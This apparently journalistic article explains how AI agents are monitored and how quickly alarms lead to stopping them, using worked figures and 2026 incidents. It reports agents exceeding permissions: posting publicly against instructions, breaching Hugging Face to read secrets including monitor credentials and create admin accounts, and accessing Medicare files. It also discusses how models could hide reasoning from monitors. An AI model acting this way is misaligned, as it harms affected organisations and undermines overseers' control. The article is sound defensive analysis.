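When a score crosses the threshold, the software can alert someone while the agent continues, or pause the agent first. OpenAI's long-horizon monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines it and can resume the work after a false alarm. The user usually knows best what the task requires, but can't see other people's sessions and may be impatient to finish. Serious alarms therefore also need to reach someone on call with the authority to stop every affected agent. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve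 its restart.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Someone has to save the record of its actions, remove any accounts or files it created, replace passwords it may have read and correct its work. They then have to find the cause and test a fix before restoring access, preferably for a few users at first.

### Adding up the delays

The time from the first recognisable sign of trouble to the moment the agent stops is

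$$D = t_{score} + t_{notify} + t_{decide} + t_{stop}.$$

The four parts are the times it takes for the monitor to flag the problem, for the alert to reach someone, for that person to decide and for the agent to be stopped. If harm begins $w$ minutes after the first sign, the response prevents it only when $D$ is less than $w$. Otherwise the harm lasts $D - w$ minutes.

Suppose a customer-service agent starts paying $40 refunds to people who never bought anything, one every 30 seconds. The monitor scores the agent's record every five minutes. An alert takes two minutes to reach the person on call, who needs 15 minutes to get to a computer and decide what to do, and stopping the agent takes another three. The agent could therefore run for up to 25 minutes and pay 50 refunds, or $2,000. Scoring every refund immediately would save at most five minutes. An automatic pause would save 17 minutes,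 because it wouldn't have to wait for a person to get the alert and decide, and would limit the loss to $640.

Under OpenAI's targets, notifying staff and waiting for them to assess a severe alert can take an hour before anyone starts to stop the agent. The company aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 1,200 actions in an hour. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as the eventual aim.

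### A hundred false alarms a day

Automatic pauses would be an easy choice if alarms were usually right. But harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which two are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

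$$2 \times 0.95 = 1.9 \text{ true alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}998 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false ones.}$$

If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $m$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless actions it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here, harmful actions cause 1.9 per cent of the alarms, or about one in 54. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take one person eight and a half hours, more than a normal working day. The reviewer is also looking for rare signals, which people tend to miss. Participants in the Magentic-UI study caught about half of the wrong answers. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful actions that the monitor flags, the monitor and reviewer together stop 47.5 per cent of harmful actions, compared with the 95 per cent that the monitor flags.

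Improving the monitor's detection rate would hardly change the reviewer's work, because even a perfect rate would add only one true alarm every ten days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave only 12 alarms a day, about one in six of them real. But if the company does this by raising the alarm threshold, the monitor will probably catch fewer harmful actions. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, it would miss one every two and a half days instead of every ten.

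A second monitor can avoid much of this trade-off by checking only the actions that the first one flags. If it keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, the reviewer gets about seven alarms a day, of which roughly one in four is real. Together, the two monitors catch 90 per cent of harmful actions. This calculation assumes that they make different mistakes, which is less likely if both use the same model.

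By the same figures, a company that automatically pauses the agent at every alarm from the single monitor pays for 54 pauses to catch one harmful action. Automatic pausing is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented would cost more than 54 pauses. If a pause costs $5, the total is $270, which is worth paying to prevent a wrong payment of $10,000 but not a badly formatted report.

### What monitoring costs

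Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that most companies lack the monitoring systems that regulators assume they have. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every reasoning step and tool request would be too expensive to be practical. The records are also spread among several companies, which may not share them. A common format for these records would help, but it would need privacy rules from the start, since a complete log would contain the clients' financial histories.

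Running one AI model to watch another also costs money. Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, originally added about 23 per cent to computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company reduced this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged. Checking an agent's long sessions may cost more than checking single outputs, so other companies can't assume the same saving.

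People then have to review the alarms. Cybersecurity analysts can receive thousands of alerts a day, and 71 per cent of people working in security operations centres report burnout, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The bank's reviewers would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible refusal from a discriminatory one.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring riskier agents more closely, so an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings. They also cite network security, where companies may log only one in every 1,000 packets of data. Such a sample is good for measuring common events, but in the example above it would include a harmful action only once every 500 days on average. A company should therefore not rely on sampling to catch rare, serious harmful actions.

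Critics of monitoring would rather restrict what agents can do. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. The two methods also complement each other, because a monitor has fewer kinds of action to judge when an agent has fewer permissions.

### Four incidents in 2026

Incidents at OpenAI and Meta show where the time goes in practice:

| Case | Start | Detection | Stop | Correction | Gradual or abrupt? |
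|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | During limited internal use | During the same period | OpenAI paused access | New tests, training and monitoring before limited access returned | Both |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | From 19 July | Removal of accounts and rebuilding from 20 July | Gradual change over weeks, then an abrupt intrusion |
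| Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Nobody intervened | Repairs under way by 14 September | Abrupt |
| Meta's internal agent | March | Within about two hours | After about two hours | Exposure ended, followed by a security review | Abrupt |

OpenAI gave no dates for the start, detection or pause in the long-horizon case, so outsiders can't calculate those delays. The model could work alone for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. That hour would have given a sequence monitor time to pause it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. This departure from instructions was abrupt, but OpenAI also found that its models gradually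 became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to the tests, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

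Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the intrusion began, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

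Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a server and created an administrator account. The first of these events came at 14:43, so a pause within 30 minutes of the alarm, as the new rule requires for severe alerts that staff can't explain, would have come before all three. Responders did not delete the new account until 00:55 the next day. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started to rebuild the affected systems. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

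OpenAI says that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, and it is easier to detect an incident that has already happened. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and the main delay came from the staff's decision to let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule addresses this by requiring staff to pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false.

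The agents' behaviour had changed gradually before the intrusion. OpenAI later found that during training, the model mainly responsible had increasingly probed parts of its environment outside its tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Tracking how often the model did this during training could have given weeks of warning. Some agents also drifted during the tests. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the group. The 22 per cent of tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that makes no progress for a long time is therefore a good candidate for an earlier check.

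Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the alarms in June or the response on 19 July.

The investigation led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found another incident. In June it had asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it abruptly turned to unauthorised actions within that single task and accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence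 that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November show how the delays added up. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence, with dates in Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
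| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email until security staff noticed it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From then until they confirmed the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which security staff checked in a "daily sweep". Daily checks should have found it sooner, so either a sweep missed it or the sweeps were more than a day apart. Even so, a faster response at Services Australia could have shortened the 88 days by only a few.

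OpenAI may have waited to report the access because it wanted to understand it first, but its first report was still inaccurate. The September email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public account later that month said that the model had accessed some. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more incidents.

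The incident at Meta was much shorter. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, an employee followed the advice, and sensitive data became visible to unauthorised engineers. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* puts it at nearly two. Meta confirmed that an incident occurred and gave it the company's second-highest severity rating, but the details come from press reports.

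A monitor of the agent's tools could have stopped the unauthorised post, but might have missed the exposure, because a person made the change that caused it. The company also needed to monitor who could access the data, regardless of whether a person or an agent had changed the permissions.

### Checking the monitor

The operator should first check where the monitor is running. OpenAI already had monitors reading its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It now requires them for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever its more capable Astra models use tools. Regularly comparing a list of all the places where agents run with a list of the places the monitor covers would reveal such gaps.

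The number of alarms is a poor guide to whether the monitor still works. In the earlier example, a monitor that stopped catching any harmful actions would raise about 100 alarms a day instead of 102, a change too small to notice. The operator has to test the monitor on actions known to be harmful, for instance by replaying old sessions. If it catches 95 of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 89 and 98 per cent for cases of that kind. Some of the test cases should be ones its developers haven't used to improve it, since otherwise the test will overestimate the detection rate.

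OpenAI tested its long-horizon monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. But one miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. Operators should grade a miss by what the action could have done, since a similar command may not time out.

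A good test result also goes out of date. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, so tests designed for them did not show how a more persistent model would behave. A change of task can matter as much as a change of model. A monitor developed on coding sessions may flag twice as many harmless actions when the agent starts handling invoices, which would double the reviewer's work. Operators should therefore repeat the tests for each new model, tool or type of task, and at regular intervals even when they haven't changed anything.

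Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also useful only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. If developers penalise a model in training for writing about forbidden actions, it may learn to take those actions without writing about them. A later model might also write less, or use shorthand that the monitor misreads. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrote quite openly, so the incident is not evidence that any of this has already happened, but later models may be less open.

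The operator can measure how much a monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning by testing it on the same sessions with and without that reasoning. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of harmful sessions with the reasoning and 60 per cent without it. If a new model's reasoning were uninformative, the detection rate could fall towards 60 per cent. If the rate with reasoning fell when a new model arrived but the rate without it stayed the same, that would suggest the new model's reasoning was less informative.

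The monitor also needs protection from the agents it watches. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Operators should keep such credentials where no agent can reach them.

A test of the monitor should continue after the alarm until the agent has stopped. The operator can start harmless runs that imitate a serious problem, both during the day and at night, and record when the monitor flags each run, when someone answers, when that person decides what to do and when the last process ends. These times give a measured value for $D$. If $D$ is 70 minutes and an agent could do serious harm in 20, the operator has to shorten the response or take away the agent's ability to do that harm.
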